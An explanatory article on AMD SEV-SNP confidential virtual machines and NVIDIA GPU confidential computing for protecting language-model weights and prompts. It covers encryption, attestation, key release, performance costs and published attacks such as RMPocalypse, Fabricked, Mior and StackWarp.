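# AMD SEV-SNP confidential virtual machines and their use for protected AI inference

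## How SEV-SNP isolates a virtual machine and proves what it runs

AMD SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is a feature of EPYC server processors. It encrypts a virtual machine's memory, stops the rest of the server's software from altering that memory, and provides a signed statement of what the virtual machine contained when it started. AMD described the feature in 2020 and has shipped it since 2021. It matters most in rented computing, where one party owns the data and another owns the machine. For example, a language model may run on a server whose operator should see neither the model's weights (its learned numbers) nor users' prompts.

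In an ordinary cloud, customers share physical servers. On each server, a program called the hypervisor creates virtual machines, which behave like separate computers, and assigns them memory and processor time. The server and the software that runs it, including the hypervisor, are called the host, and a virtual machine with its own operating system and programs is called a guest. The hypervisor can read and write all of a guest's memory. Encrypting the disk and the network does not keep data from the hypervisor, because a program has to decrypt the data before computing with it, which leaves the plain data and the keys in memory. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) notes that cloud providers respond with background checks, access audits and separated networks, but these leave the underlying access in place.

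AMD closed off that access in stages. SEV, introduced in 2016, gave each guest its own memory-encryption key, so a hypervisor reading guest memory gets ciphertext. But the processor still saved the guest's registers unencrypted whenever the guest paused, which left them exposed. SEV-ES, introduced in 2017, encrypted them. A hypervisor could still corrupt memory it could not read, for instance by restoring an old encrypted copy. SEV-SNP, which AMD (2020) introduced in a white paper that January, blocks such changes when software makes them. It also lets a guest request signed reports at any time, while earlier versions allowed this only at launch. The EPYC 7003 series processors were the first to support SEV-SNP, according to AMD's overview of the technology.

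A confidential VM is a virtual machine with memory and registers that the hardware shields from the host. It is one kind of trusted execution environment, a hardware-isolated area that can prove to outsiders what was loaded into it.

### Who is inside the boundary

In the white paper, AMD trusts only the processor chip, the AMD Secure Processor and the guest. The AMD Secure Processor is a small separate processor on the same chip that holds the keys, sets up SEV-SNP and signs reports. AMD treats everything else as hostile, including the hypervisor, the host's boot firmware, device drivers, other virtual machines and attached devices, and assumes that these parts may act together against the guest. For SEV and SEV-ES, AMD had assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, which might have bugs but was not malicious. The processor's protection does not cover a GPU, because a GPU is an attached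 device.

Trusting the chip means trusting AMD, including its manufacturing, firmware and custody of the root signing keys. Asad and colleagues say this trades trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one, which seems fair.

Some threats are outside SEV-SNP's design. It does not guarantee availability, because the hypervisor can refuse to run a guest or stop it at any moment. Many side channels also remain. A side channel is an indirect trace of a computation, such as its timing or the order in which it touches memory, and the hypervisor can observe much of both because it schedules the guest and manages its memory. AMD leaves most of this to the guest's programmers, whom it expects to write sensitive code so that its timing and memory accesses do not depend on secrets. AMD's security bulletin *SNPeek* (2026) still took this position after researchers released a toolkit for measuring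 such leaks on production hardware, and it classed every side-channel technique in their paper as known and out of scope.

SEV-SNP protects against only some physical attacks. Encryption stops a thief from removing the memory modules and reading them elsewhere. The white paper excludes attacks on the memory bus while the guest is running, on the grounds that they are complex and need local access and considerable resources. Asad and colleagues point out that the company running the hypervisor usually also owns the building, so the customer relies on it for physical security while distrusting it as the hypervisor's operator.

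### Memory encryption

Data is unencrypted inside the chip, in registers and caches. Encryption engines in the chip's memory controllers encrypt it on its way out to DRAM, the memory modules on the circuit board. For each new guest, the Secure Processor generates a random key and loads it into the controllers. Every memory access carries an address space identifier (ASID), a number that identifies the guest, and the controller uses it to select the key. No software on the main processor can read the keys.

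The cipher is AES, which works on blocks of 16 bytes. AMD (2022), in guidance for programmers, describes the construction as XOR-encrypt-XOR. In symbols, a block P stored at physical address a becomes

C = E_K(P ⊕ T(a)) ⊕ T(a)

where E_K is AES under the guest's key K, ⊕ is bitwise exclusive-or, and T(a) is a "tweak" computed from the address. Since the second EPYC generation the tweak has also included a random value drawn when the server boots. Older processors with SEV-SNP use 128-bit keys; from the EPYC 9004 series on, a 256-bit version called AES-XTS is available, built on the same idea. Because of the tweak, equal values at different addresses look different in DRAM, and a block of ciphertext copied to another address decrypts to garbage.

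However, because nothing in the formula changes between writes, the same value at the same address always gives the same ciphertext while a guest runs. An attacker who knows that a guest stored zero at some address, and who noted the ciphertext, can tell whenever that address holds zero again. AMD's guidance describes a more damaging case, in which a common routine for computing digital signatures goes through a secret key bit by bit and uses each bit to decide whether to swap two stored values. An attacker who watches whether the ciphertext at the two addresses changes may be able to infer the key without decrypting anything. Each suggested remedy requires programmers to change their code, for example to write each result to a new address or pad each value with a counter.

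Ciphertext hiding instead stops the hypervisor from reading the ciphertext. When this optional feature is on, the host's reads of private guest memory return a constant value, 0xff, as Kalra (2025) explains in the AMD patch that adds support to *KVM*, the Linux hypervisor. AMD offers the feature on Zen 5 processors, and a guest's owner can set a launch policy that requires it. The feature doesn't change the underlying encryption, so the ciphertext still repeats. According to the 2022 guidance, someone with physical access could also observe it by monitoring the wires between processor and memory. Ciphertext hiding doesn't protect against this because it only filters reads that pass through the processor.

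The guest must share some memory with the host to use a network card or a disk. A bit in the guest's page tables marks each page (a 4 KB block of memory) as private or shared, and the guest's key encrypts only the private pages. Data that passes through shared pages needs separate protection, such as the TLS encryption used for web traffic. The guest also needs certain services from the hypervisor, which can no longer read the guest's registers to see what it is requesting. Instead, the processor raises an exception inside the guest, called #VC, and the guest's handler copies only the necessary values into a shared page. The guest must treat the hypervisor's reply as untrusted. In the white paper's example, the hypervisor understates the size of the area needed for saving registers, so the guest reserves too little memory and the processor writes past the end of it. To prevent this, the Secure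 Processor can check the hypervisor's description of the processor before the guest relies on it.

### The Reverse Map Table

Encryption keeps the hypervisor from reading guest memory but does little to stop it from tampering with that memory. The hypervisor controls a second set of page tables, which translates the addresses the guest treats as physical into actual locations in DRAM. Under SEV and SEV-ES, a hostile hypervisor could therefore restore an old copy of a page, overwrite it with junk, map two guest addresses to one physical page, or move a guest address to a different page, all without the encryption key. SEV-SNP adds the rule that a guest reading a private page "must always read the value it last wrote" or get an exception.

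The Reverse Map Table (RMP) enforces most of this rule. There is one table for the whole server, with one entry for each physical page that guests may use. An entry records

- whether the page belongs to a guest or to the firmware, and which guest (by its ASID);
- the guest address at which the page belongs;
- a Validated bit, which shows whether the guest has accepted the page;
- the page's size, its access permissions, and flags for pages with a special role, such as those that hold saved registers.

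When a guest accesses private memory, the processor first translates the address and then looks up the entry for the resulting physical page. The access fails unless the entry lists this guest as the owner, records the same guest address as the one in use, and has its Validated bit set. When the hypervisor writes to a page, the processor checks that the page does not belong to a guest. Hypervisor reads skip this check because encryption already protects guest memory from them. Attached devices' direct memory accesses are checked against the same table.

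Assigning a page takes two instructions. The hypervisor runs RMPUPDATE, which records the page's new owner and guest address and always clears the Validated bit. The guest then runs PVALIDATE, which sets the bit. Only the guest can do this for its own memory, and it must never validate the same guest address twice.

A remapping attack shows why. Let A be a guest address and let X and Y be two physical pages.

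1. The hypervisor has assigned X to the guest at A, and the guest has validated it. The entry for X now holds the guest's ASID, the address A and Validated = 1. The guest writes its data.
2. The hypervisor runs RMPUPDATE on Y with the same guest and the same address A. The hardware creates the entry with Validated = 0.
3. The hypervisor edits its page tables so that A leads to Y.
4. The guest reads A. The processor arrives at Y and finds the right owner and the right address, but Validated = 0. It raises #VC inside the guest.
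5. The guest's handler finds that the guest has already validated A. Only a change behind its back can explain the fault, so the guest shuts down or takes other steps to protect itself.

If the guest ran PVALIDATE again at step 5, both X and Y would have valid entries for A. The hypervisor could then switch between them, and the guest would see some of its writes and miss others. The protection therefore depends on the guest's kernel following the rule as well as on the hardware.

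The table takes up about 0.4 percent of the memory it describes. Linux kernel documentation's *AMD Memory Encryption* gives 16 bytes per entry and one entry per 4 KB page, so a server with 1 TiB of memory needs 2^28 entries, or 4 GiB. The checks also take some time, even for software unrelated to confidential VMs. A newer feature that AMD (2026) has specified lets the hypervisor and ordinary guests skip them in 1 GB regions that contain no SEV-SNP guest memory.

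The RMP determines which software may write to a page and where the page may appear. The processor does not check, when it reads a block from DRAM, that the block is the one it last stored there. That check would require a cryptographic tag for each block and some protection against replaying old blocks with their old tags. SEV-SNP uses such a tag only for guest pages that the hypervisor moves out to disk, not for pages in live memory. The Secure Processor computes the tag, keeps it in a page that the hypervisor cannot write, and checks it when the guest page returns. People often call what the RMP provides "memory integrity", which can mislead. Asad and colleagues write in their abstract that SEV-SNP "detects any tampering with guest memory at the point of access", but AMD claims less in its own documents. In its white paper, AMD describes preventing "software-based integrity attacks" and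 says that the RMP enforces access control.

Someone who can alter signals on the memory bus could therefore record the ciphertext at an address and put it back later. The old value would decrypt correctly because the key and the tweak would be the same. No RMP check would fail, since no software had written anything. The RMP is also stored in DRAM, as AMD's *SEV Secure Nested Paging Firmware ABI Specification* (2025) notes. This is consistent with a threat model that excludes live attacks on the bus, but researchers have since carried out such attacks.

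### Attestation

These protections keep the guest safe from its host, but the guest's owner has no evidence that they are in place. The host might have started the guest without SEV-SNP or altered the program before loading it. Attestation provides that evidence in a report that the chip signs.

It begins with the launch. The initial image reaches the server unencrypted, so it must contain no secrets. The hypervisor hands it to the Secure Processor piece by piece, and the Secure Processor places each page in guest memory while computing a running hash. The hash function is SHA-384, which reduces any input to a 384-bit fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the input changes. In outline, with ‖ for joining data together, page n updates the digest D as follows:

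D_n = SHA-384(D_(n−1) ‖ SHA-384(contents) ‖ guest address ‖ page type ‖ permissions)

Each step includes the result of the previous one, so the final value, the launch measurement, depends on every measured byte, where each page was placed and the order of loading. For a typical Linux guest, it covers the virtual machine's boot firmware, the kernel and its command line, the initial file system and the starting register values. It leaves out the contents of a few special pages, including one that holds keys that differ between launches and another that holds the hypervisor's description of the processor. *The Definitive SEV Guest API Documentation*, part of the Linux kernel documentation, explains that the firmware checks this description at launch instead.

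The measurement does not cover files that the guest later opens from disk or code that it downloads. A measured kernel can extend the chain of trust to the disk by checking it against a known hash, but whoever builds the image has to set up this check.

Before the guest runs, the owner can also supply a signed identity block that contains the expected measurement and policy. If either differs from what the Secure Processor finds, the launch fails.

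Once running, the guest requests an attestation report from the Secure Processor over an encrypted channel. The hypervisor carries the messages but cannot read them. Horvat (2024), in *Formal Security Analysis of the AMD SEV-SNP*, built a formal model of this software interface and found that the messages are platform-agnostic, a design weakness that can be exploited to compromise the integrity of attestation reports.

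The main fields of a report are these.

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Measurement | The final launch digest |
| Policy | Rules fixed at launch, such as whether the guest allows debugging or requires ciphertext hiding |
| Report data | 64 bytes that the guest supplies with its request |
| Firmware versions | Security version numbers of the Secure Processor's firmware and the processor's microcode |
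| Platform information | Whether ciphertext hiding is on, whether the boot-time check for memory aliases completed, and similar settings |
| Chip ID | A value unique to the processor |
| Signature | An ECDSA P-384 signature over the rest |

The 64 bytes of report data help protect against a dishonest host, which could replay an old but genuine report, or show a customer the report of a sound guest while connecting the customer to something else. To prevent replay, the verifier sends a nonce (a random number used once), and the guest puts it into the report data. The guest also creates a key pair in its private memory and includes a hash of the public key. A customer who then opens an encrypted session with that key knows that the session ends inside the guest that the report describes. If these values don't fit in 64 bytes, the guest includes a single hash of them all instead.

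The signing key is the VCEK (Versioned Chip Endorsement Key). The chip derives it from a secret fused into the silicon and from the firmware version numbers, so each chip has a different key for each set of versions. Old firmware cannot compute a newer version's key, so it cannot sign reports as a patched version. According to AMD's firmware specification, current firmware can, by design, compute the key for any earlier version, and a hypervisor can have reports signed with an older version's key while customers fetch certificates for the new one. Cloud providers can instead use the VLEK, which AMD derives from a seed held for each provider. VLEK certificates do not identify the individual chip.

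AMD vouches for the VCEK through a chain of certificates. A root key (the ARK) signs an intermediate key for each processor family (the ASK), and the ASK signs each VCEK's certificate. Asad and colleagues describe the verifier's steps for a VCEK-signed report in roughly this order.

1. Receive the report and read from it the chip ID, the firmware versions and the processor model.
2. Fetch the matching certificates and the revocation list from AMD's key server.
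3. Check the chain from root to VCEK. The root must match a copy that the verifier already had, since an attacker on the network could substitute a false one. The VCEK certificate must name the same chip and versions as the report, and AMD must not have revoked it.
4. Check the report's signature with the VCEK's public key.
5. Check the contents. The measurement must equal the expected one, the firmware must be recent enough, the report data must contain the right nonce or key hash, and the policy must forbid debugging.

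A valid signature at step 4 shows only that the report came from a genuine AMD chip. A guest still gets a properly signed report if its policy permits debugging, which allows a firmware command to decrypt the guest's memory. The owner should therefore wait until after step 5 to send the guest anything secret, such as the key to its disk.

Step 5 also works only if the verifier knows what measurement to expect. Someone has to compute it from the same firmware, kernel and settings, and each build must produce byte-identical components, because even a different timestamp in a compiled file changes the measurement.

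A matching measurement shows which code was loaded at launch, but not whether that code is safe. The chip will sign the measurement of an image even if the image contains a back door. The measurement also stays the same after launch, so if an attacker breaks into the running guest through a kernel bug, the next report will carry the same value. The customer needs some other reason to trust the image, such as knowing that people they trust have read the source code, rebuilt the image and obtained the same measurement.

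## Running a model on an NVIDIA GPU and protecting its weights

SEV-SNP protects data in the processor and in the guest's own memory, but large language models usually run on GPUs. A GPU needs the weights and prompts unencrypted in its own memory. They reach it over PCIe, the link between the processor and its expansion cards, where the host can read and alter them. On an ordinary GPU, the host can also read the card's memory directly and change its settings, so a confidential VM that used such a card would expose its weights and prompts to the host.

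NVIDIA's remedy is a confidential-computing mode for GPUs, first sold with the Hopper-generation H100. The mode works only with a confidential VM based on SEV-SNP or Intel's counterpart, TDX. NVIDIA publishes little about how the mode works internally. Gu, Stephen and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University reconstructed much of the design in *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025). They used a server with two EPYC 9634 processors, SEV-SNP and H100s, and modified NVIDIA's open-source kernel driver to log what passed between guest and GPU. For the closed components, they relied on patents, talks and guesses labeled as such.

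### From boot to first prompt

The hypervisor starts the guest and assigns it a GPU. The host may already have changed the card's firmware or turned off confidential mode, so the guest has to check the card's state before using it.

When the card boots, a small boot processor checks NVIDIA's signature on the firmware of the GPU System Processor (GSP), which manages the card's resources. The GSP then checks and starts SEC2, a security processor that verifies and decrypts incoming commands. A firewall blocks the host from most of the card's control registers and from a protected region that can cover about 90 percent of GPU memory. The H100 doesn't encrypt this memory. The memory chips share a package with the GPU's cores, and NVIDIA considers it impractical for an attacker to open the package and probe the connections.

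Next, the guest's driver and the GSP agree on a shared secret using SPDM (Security Protocol and Data Model), a standard protocol for authenticating devices and setting up encrypted sessions. Both sides derive separate keys from this secret for different channels and directions. The H100 has 44 keys, 32 of them for the copy engines that move data in bulk.

The GPU also produces its own attestation report, which gives the card's identity, firmware measurements and security settings. The report's signature traces back to a key that NVIDIA burns into each chip. Software in the guest can itself check the report. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes an online service that checks it together with the SEV-SNP or TDX evidence. The report describes the device but not the model, so a verifier has to rely on the guest's measurement to know what software will use the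 card.

The GPU cannot read the guest's private memory, so data passes through a staging buffer in shared memory. The guest encrypts the data with a session key and writes the ciphertext to the buffer. A copy engine on the GPU fetches it, checks an authentication tag and decrypts it into the protected region of GPU memory. Results come back the same way. Each channel keeps a counter that advances with every message, so a recorded message fails the check if the host sends it again. SEV-SNP has no such replay protection for the guest's live memory.

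Once the guest can trust the GPU, it downloads the encrypted weights, presents its attestation evidence to a key service, and receives the decryption key. A user's software can then check the guest's attestation report and encrypt a prompt with the public key tied to that report. If the measured image includes the program that checks the GPU, the user's check of the report also covers the GPU, because that program can refuse to load the model on a GPU that fails its check.

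Where the prompt is decrypted also affects who can read it. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), by the AI security company Pattern Labs and Claude's developer, Anthropic, describes a common alternative in which the service provider decrypts web traffic before forwarding it to the confidential VM. This setup can still protect the weights, but the provider sees every prompt.

### What the host can still see

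Gu and colleagues tested the firewall by reading the H100's whole 16 MB register space four bytes at a time, as an attacker on the host would. With confidential mode off, 7.94 percent of reads returned a nonzero value, compared with 0.02 percent (1,042 locations) with it on. Almost all the other reads in confidential mode returned zero. NVIDIA has not documented what those 1,042 locations are for, and the researchers ask it to do so.

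They then followed each kind of traffic between guest and GPU.

| Traffic | What confidential mode protects | What the host can see or change |
|---|---|---|
| Driver commands to the GSP | Contents of commands and replies | Message headers, queue positions and the table that locates them |
| Small memory transfers through the GSP | The data | Timing that separates 4,096-byte transfers from much smaller ones |
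| Reports of memory faults | The fault details | A pointer that moves with each fault |
| Memory management | Most commands and completion signals | Queue pointers and completion signals of the channel that sets up the others |
| Wiping of freed memory | Commands carry a signature | Readable commands, forgeable completion signals |
| User data and GPU programs | Probably encrypted, judging by the keys in use | Unclear, because NVIDIA's software here is closed |

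An attacker can easily find the command queue because its address table begins with the table's own address, so they can scan memory for a page whose first value matches its location. They can then use the headers to help identify which type of command the driver sent. By changing the queue positions, the host may be able to make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands, although it cannot forge their contents. SEC2's signals that it has finished wiping memory are forgeable because SEC2 can decrypt but cannot encrypt, so it sends them unencrypted.

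None of these experiments recovered weights or prompts. In the slides for their conference talk, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the researchers conclude that the system "secures bulk data, but not always the context around it". They reported all their findings to NVIDIA's product security team, but their paper doesn't mention a reply. Newer drivers have separate keys for wiping memory. One is unused, and the researchers guess that NVIDIA may later use it to encrypt the commands.

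### Several GPUs and direct access to memory

The largest models do not fit on one GPU, but in Hopper's standard confidential mode, a confidential VM can have only one, according to NVIDIA's release notes for its 580 driver series. Hopper's alternative, Protected PCIe, allows several GPUs but does not encrypt the traffic between them over NVLink, their fast direct connection. Blackwell, the next generation, encrypts this traffic, and NVIDIA supports this for up to eight GPUs on its HGX B200 and B300 boards.

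The staging buffer is still in use, but trusted I/O is planned to replace it. With trusted I/O, the guest first checks a device and then lets it read and write private memory directly over an encrypted PCIe link. AMD calls its version SEV-TIO. The processor, the GPU and the software must all support it. Gu and colleagues report that Hopper and Blackwell still used staging buffers with NVIDIA's 590 driver. Linux 6.19 added the first support for PCIe encryption and device authentication in February 2026, with more planned. In June, *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?* (Verma and Drean, 2026) still described trusted I/O as the next step. NVIDIA counts its newer Rubin architecture as the third generation of its confidential computing.

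Sources disagree about whether Blackwell encrypts GPU memory. Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025), in *Confidential LLM Inference*, write that the B100 does, but they had no access to one in confidential mode. Verma and Drean, whose company Tinfoil sells confidential inference, say that GPU memory stays unencrypted. It seems safer to assume they are right, because their account is later and they run Blackwell systems.

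### Who controls the key to the weights

In the design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the model owner encrypts the finished weights and can keep them in ordinary cloud storage. The guest image contains a general-purpose loader and no secrets, because others must be able to inspect it. The key service checks the guest's attestation report against its policy, then encrypts the weight key with the public key tied to that report, so only this guest can decrypt it.

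The key service can run in three places. The cloud provider's own key service is the most convenient, and some providers' services already accept attestation reports in their policies. But an administrator can change these policies. Pattern Labs and Anthropic give the example of an attacker who takes over the model owner's administrator account on Amazon's cloud. The attacker finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket, finds the key that protects them, edits the policy to allow their own account to decrypt, and reads the weights. The attacker doesn't need to pass an attestation check, even though every check still works as designed. The cloud provider could also get around the policy.

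The model owner can instead run a key service on its own machine. This keeps cloud administrators away from the policy, but the owner must secure the server, expose it to a network and write code to validate attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong.

The key service can also run inside the confidential VM, so that the key is created there and never leaves. However, a VM without persistent secret storage loses the key when it stops. One workaround is to keep the VM running permanently, with the key in encrypted memory.

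RAND's 2024 report on securing model weights bears on this choice. It defines five security levels, and the top two, SL4 and SL5, are meant to withstand thieves ranging from state-sponsored groups to the most capable nation-states. As Pattern Labs and Anthropic summarise it, RAND asks three things of a TEE at these levels:

- protection against physical attacks;
- a weight-encryption key generated and stored inside the TEE;
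- code that the owner has specified in advance, audited and signed.

The requirement about the key effectively means that the key service must be inside the confidential VM. With enough engineering, an SEV-SNP system could meet this requirement and the one about code. It doesn't fully protect against physical attacks, because AMD excludes live attacks on the memory bus from SEV-SNP's protections. Guards and locked server rooms can reduce the risk, but they are not part of the TEE.

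### Running a proprietary model on a customer's machines

In 2026 NVIDIA published a reference architecture for companies that want to run a proprietary model on their own servers. The model provider delivers encrypted weights and decides which measurements can unlock them. The customer runs the machines and decides what data enters and leaves. The design is meant to keep the prompts hidden from the provider and the weights hidden from the customer.

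NVIDIA's *Reference Implementations* describes a version tested with SEV-SNP on Dell servers, each with two EPYC 9555 processors and eight RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell GPUs. The security company Fortanix supplies the attestation and key services. Remote login is disabled in the guest. The model provider has to build and maintain a complete operating-system image. NVIDIA's *Limitations and Open Questions* notes that operators need their own software to spread the service over many machines.

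NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* lists what the design does not protect against:

- a malicious guest image from the model provider;
- vulnerable inference code inside the confidential VM;
- an application that logs prompts;
- a compromised administrator of the attestation or key service;
- side channels;
- physical attack;
- denial of service.

Leaving physical attacks out of the threat model matters more here than in a public cloud, because the provider wants to hide the weights from the customer, who has the server in its own building and as much time as it likes to open the case. A provider worried about a determined customer would have to rely partly on contracts and inspections. The customer also has reason to worry about the guest image, since the provider builds it and it handles the customer's data. NVIDIA suggests source review, outside audits or reproducible builds for such code,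 and the customer can restrict the guest's network connections.

### Which thefts remain possible

Encrypted storage, key release and confidential computing together block several direct ways to steal the weights. A host administrator cannot dump them from guest memory, and a thief who copies the disk gets only ciphertext. A modified image fails attestation and receives no key. These protections matter because many people in a data centre have the access needed for such attacks.

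The weights are protected only once the owner encrypts them. Unencrypted copies on the training cluster, in backups or on a researcher's machine are not protected, and a thief would probably look there first. Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest destroying those copies once the encrypted one is in place, or training the model inside a TEE as well.

Leaks through code in the guest are harder to rule out. The loader must decrypt the weights, and attestation confirms only that it is the approved loader. A bug in how it parses prompts, or in a library such as PyTorch, could let an attacker send the weights out over a permitted connection. If the key policy still accepts an old image with a known flaw, an attacker can also start that image, pass attestation and then exploit the flaw. The owner therefore has to remove the measurements of retired images from the policy.

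An attacker who steals administrator rights can defeat the scheme wherever an administrator can change the key policy. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key. For especially risky models, they recommend keeping the key service offline except when a guest needs to load the weights. Breaking SEV-SNP would also expose the GPU's data, because the guest holds the session keys.

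### What it costs in speed

Microsoft's Azure sells virtual machines that pair SEV-SNP with an H100 as NCCads_H100_v5. Chrapek and colleagues rented one with an EPYC 9V84 processor and compared it with Azure's non-confidential equivalent. The other measurements here come from Intel TDX systems. Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) used Google's cloud for *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, while NVIDIA and Tinfoil tested Blackwell servers.

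| Study | Hardware | Model | Loss of throughput |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100, AMD EPYC | Llama2 7B | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Mistral-7B | 15.0% |
| Wang and colleagues | One H100, Intel TDX | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 17.5% |
| NVIDIA | HGX B300, Intel TDX | Qwen3.5-397B | 1.0–7.5% |
| Verma and Drean | Eight B300s, Intel TDX | Kimi K2.6 | 30–48% |

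Wang and colleagues report 17.7 and 21.1 percent, but they divide the throughput gap by the confidential system's throughput. The table divides it by normal throughput, as the other studies do. NVIDIA advertises 98 percent of normal performance, but the average loss across its 14 test settings is 3.9 percent. Khan, Asad and Grunseid (2026) also found losses in the low single digits on B200s with TDX when the software was configured correctly.

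Most of the variation in overhead comes from how often a workload crosses the link between processor and GPU. Arithmetic inside the GPU runs at almost full speed. But Verma and Drean found that launching one operation on a B300 took 26 microseconds in confidential mode, compared with 7.4 microseconds normally, and producing a token can take hundreds or thousands of operations. Inference software usually records the sequence of operations once and replays it with a single command. When Verma and Drean turned this feature off, the overhead grew by another 25 to 35 percentage points.

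The slowdown is smaller on busy servers because each launch does more work. On eight B300s, the delay between tokens rose by 118 percent with one short request at a time and by 49 percent with 32 long ones. Splitting a model over more GPUs increases the slowdown because each exchange between them takes an extra 10 to 15 microseconds.

Performance depends just as much on software. After each token, the GPU copies a small result back to the CPU. In confidential mode, this copy can block the program that schedules the next step, leaving the GPU idle. NVIDIA has adapted two inference engines, TensorRT-LLM and SGLang, to handle the copy so that it doesn't block scheduling. With TensorRT-LLM, the added delay per token fell to as little as 1 percent. The Kimi results in the table come from vLLM, which lacked these changes.

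None of this explains why Wang and colleagues saw two to four times the loss that Chrapek and colleagues did on a single H100. The studies used different processors, clouds, models and request patterns, and Wang and colleagues did not profile the causes, so the gap is weak evidence that AMD's side is faster. Wang and colleagues also found that their larger model reached maximum throughput at about 32 simultaneous requests in confidential mode, compared with 40 normally. An operator who tests only at light load may therefore buy too few GPUs.

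Confidential mode slows services more if they keep switching models, because every switch sends a full set of weights through the staging buffer. Wang and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Martínez Ibarra and colleagues in which confidential mode slowed model swaps and reduced throughput. Verma and Drean report that the usual fast path to a B300 fell from 55.7 gigabytes per second to between 4 and 11 in confidential mode, while an ordinarily slower path reached 15. At those rates, loading 140 GB of weights would take about 2.5 seconds normally, 9 seconds by the fastest confidential path, and up to 35 seconds if the software kept using the usual one.

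## Attacks on SEV-SNP and the assumptions they break

A customer who accepts an attestation report relies on four assumptions that the report alone cannot prove:

- the Secure Processor set up the RMP correctly when the server booted;
- the running guest neither leaks data nor lets the host steer it;
- the secret behind the VCEK has never left the chip;
- nobody has tampered with the wires between processor and memory.

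Researchers have broken all four. By their own account, they needed physical access to the server only for attacks on the memory wires.

### The RMP is set up correctly at boot

The RMP's own entries stop the hypervisor from writing to the pages that hold the table. During boot those entries do not exist yet, so something else must guard the table while the Secure Processor fills it in. *RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) shows how a malicious hypervisor can exploit this gap. A temporary barrier kept the main processor's writes out of that part of DRAM, but the hypervisor could still leave altered values in the cache. Once the barrier was gone, those values could reach DRAM and overwrite the finished table. One 8-byte overwrite was enough to compromise the RMP.

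AMD published its bulletin in October 2025. Thomas-Krenn's *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020* lists EPYC processors from Zen 3 to Zen 5 as affected, which covers every generation that had SEV-SNP by then. SecurityWeek's *RMPocalypse* reports a severity score of 6.0 out of 10.

Fabricked, which became public in April 2026, stopped the Secure Processor's writes from reaching the table. On AMD chips, a network called the Infinity Fabric carries memory requests, and its routing settings determine whether an address leads to DRAM or to a device. Tom's Hardware describes two flaws. The boot firmware makes the two calls that lock these settings, so malicious boot firmware can skip them. The Infinity Fabric also applied device rules to the Secure Processor's requests before DRAM rules. An attacker who controlled the hypervisor and the boot firmware could therefore make the Secure Processor's setup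 writes disappear. SEV-SNP still reported a successful start, and the host could then read guest memory and forge attestation reports.

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw to a missing check in the Secure Processor's firmware. The bulletin lists the affected hardware as "some Zen 5-based products" but includes fixes for the EPYC 7003, 8004 and 9004 series as well as the Zen 5 9005 series. AMD scored the flaw at 5.9 and counted only harm to integrity, which seems inconsistent with an attack that reads guest memory.

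Mior, from another ETH Zurich project, became public in November 2026. It also redirects the Secure Processor's requests, but to a device that the attacker controls. The researchers used a graphics card's memory because they believe the Secure Processor checks the values it writes by reading them back, and the card could return them. Startup finished without errors, but part of the real RMP in DRAM remained uninitialized, including the entry that protects the table itself. The hypervisor could therefore rewrite the table's protections. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the tests outside the paper.

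The researchers tested two consequences on an EPYC 9135, a Zen 5 chip. In the first test, they turned on debugging for a confidential VM whose policy forbade it. The Secure Processor's debug commands then let them read and change the guest's memory, and the attack succeeded in all 1,000 attempts. A customer who checked the policy before sending secrets, as the verification steps require, could still lose them if the host changed the setting later.

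In the second test, the researchers copied a harmless guest's launch measurement into a malicious guest. The Secure Processor then signed attestation reports containing the harmless guest's measurement. The signature was genuine, so a key service that compared measurements would have released a model's decryption key to the malicious guest.

Both tests worked with ciphertext hiding on, which is unsurprising because ciphertext hiding limits what the hypervisor can read directly, while the Secure Processor's debug commands return decrypted memory. The attack requires control of the hypervisor and the boot firmware, plus a PCIe device such as a graphics card. The team thinks Zen 3 and Zen 4 may be affected but had no setup for changing their boot firmware. It says Mior is unrelated to Fabricked and its fix.

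The team's project page, *Mior* (2026), also lists attacks called BreakFAST and Staleus. In Staleus, the hypervisor changes a hardware bridge so that the Secure Processor and the main cores no longer read the same contents from memory. Schlüter and Shinde (2026) used this in *STALEUS* to read and write the memory of a fully attested guest. These attacks have different causes, but each exploits the host's ability to configure hardware through which the Secure Processor reaches memory. AMD can fix the individual flaws, but another overlooked setting could allow a new attack.

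### A running guest neither leaks nor can be steered

Even when the RMP is initialized correctly, the hypervisor still controls much of the processor while the guest runs. By 2024, researchers had corrupted guests by injecting interrupts and by making the processor discard recent writes held in its cache.

StackWarp, an attack that researchers at Germany's CISPA Helmholtz Center published in January 2026, changes the guest's stack pointer. This register marks the place in memory where a program keeps return addresses and local variables, so a wrong value can make the program use the wrong data or continue at the wrong instruction. With simultaneous multithreading (SMT), an EPYC core can run two threads at once. A malicious hypervisor on one thread could flip an undocumented configuration bit and shift the stack pointer of a guest on the other. *StackWarp* (2026) describes the result as "fully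 breaking integrity", and SecurityWeek's *New ‘StackWarp’ Attack Threatens Confidential VMs on AMD Processors* reports that it lets an attacker run code inside a confidential VM.

SecurityWeek reports that the vulnerability affects Zen 1 to Zen 5, but AMD's *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability* lists the first two EPYC generations as unaffected, probably because they predate SEV-SNP. AMD fixed later generations with microcode, the low-level code that controls the processor's cores. When SMT is turned off, a core has no second thread from which to attack.

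AMD scored StackWarp at 3.2, or "low", under one version of the standard severity scale and 4.6 under a newer one. The scale lowers the score when an attacker needs administrator rights. This suits most software but not SEV-SNP, which exists to protect guests from the server's administrator, so customers of confidential VMs should probably give these scores little weight.

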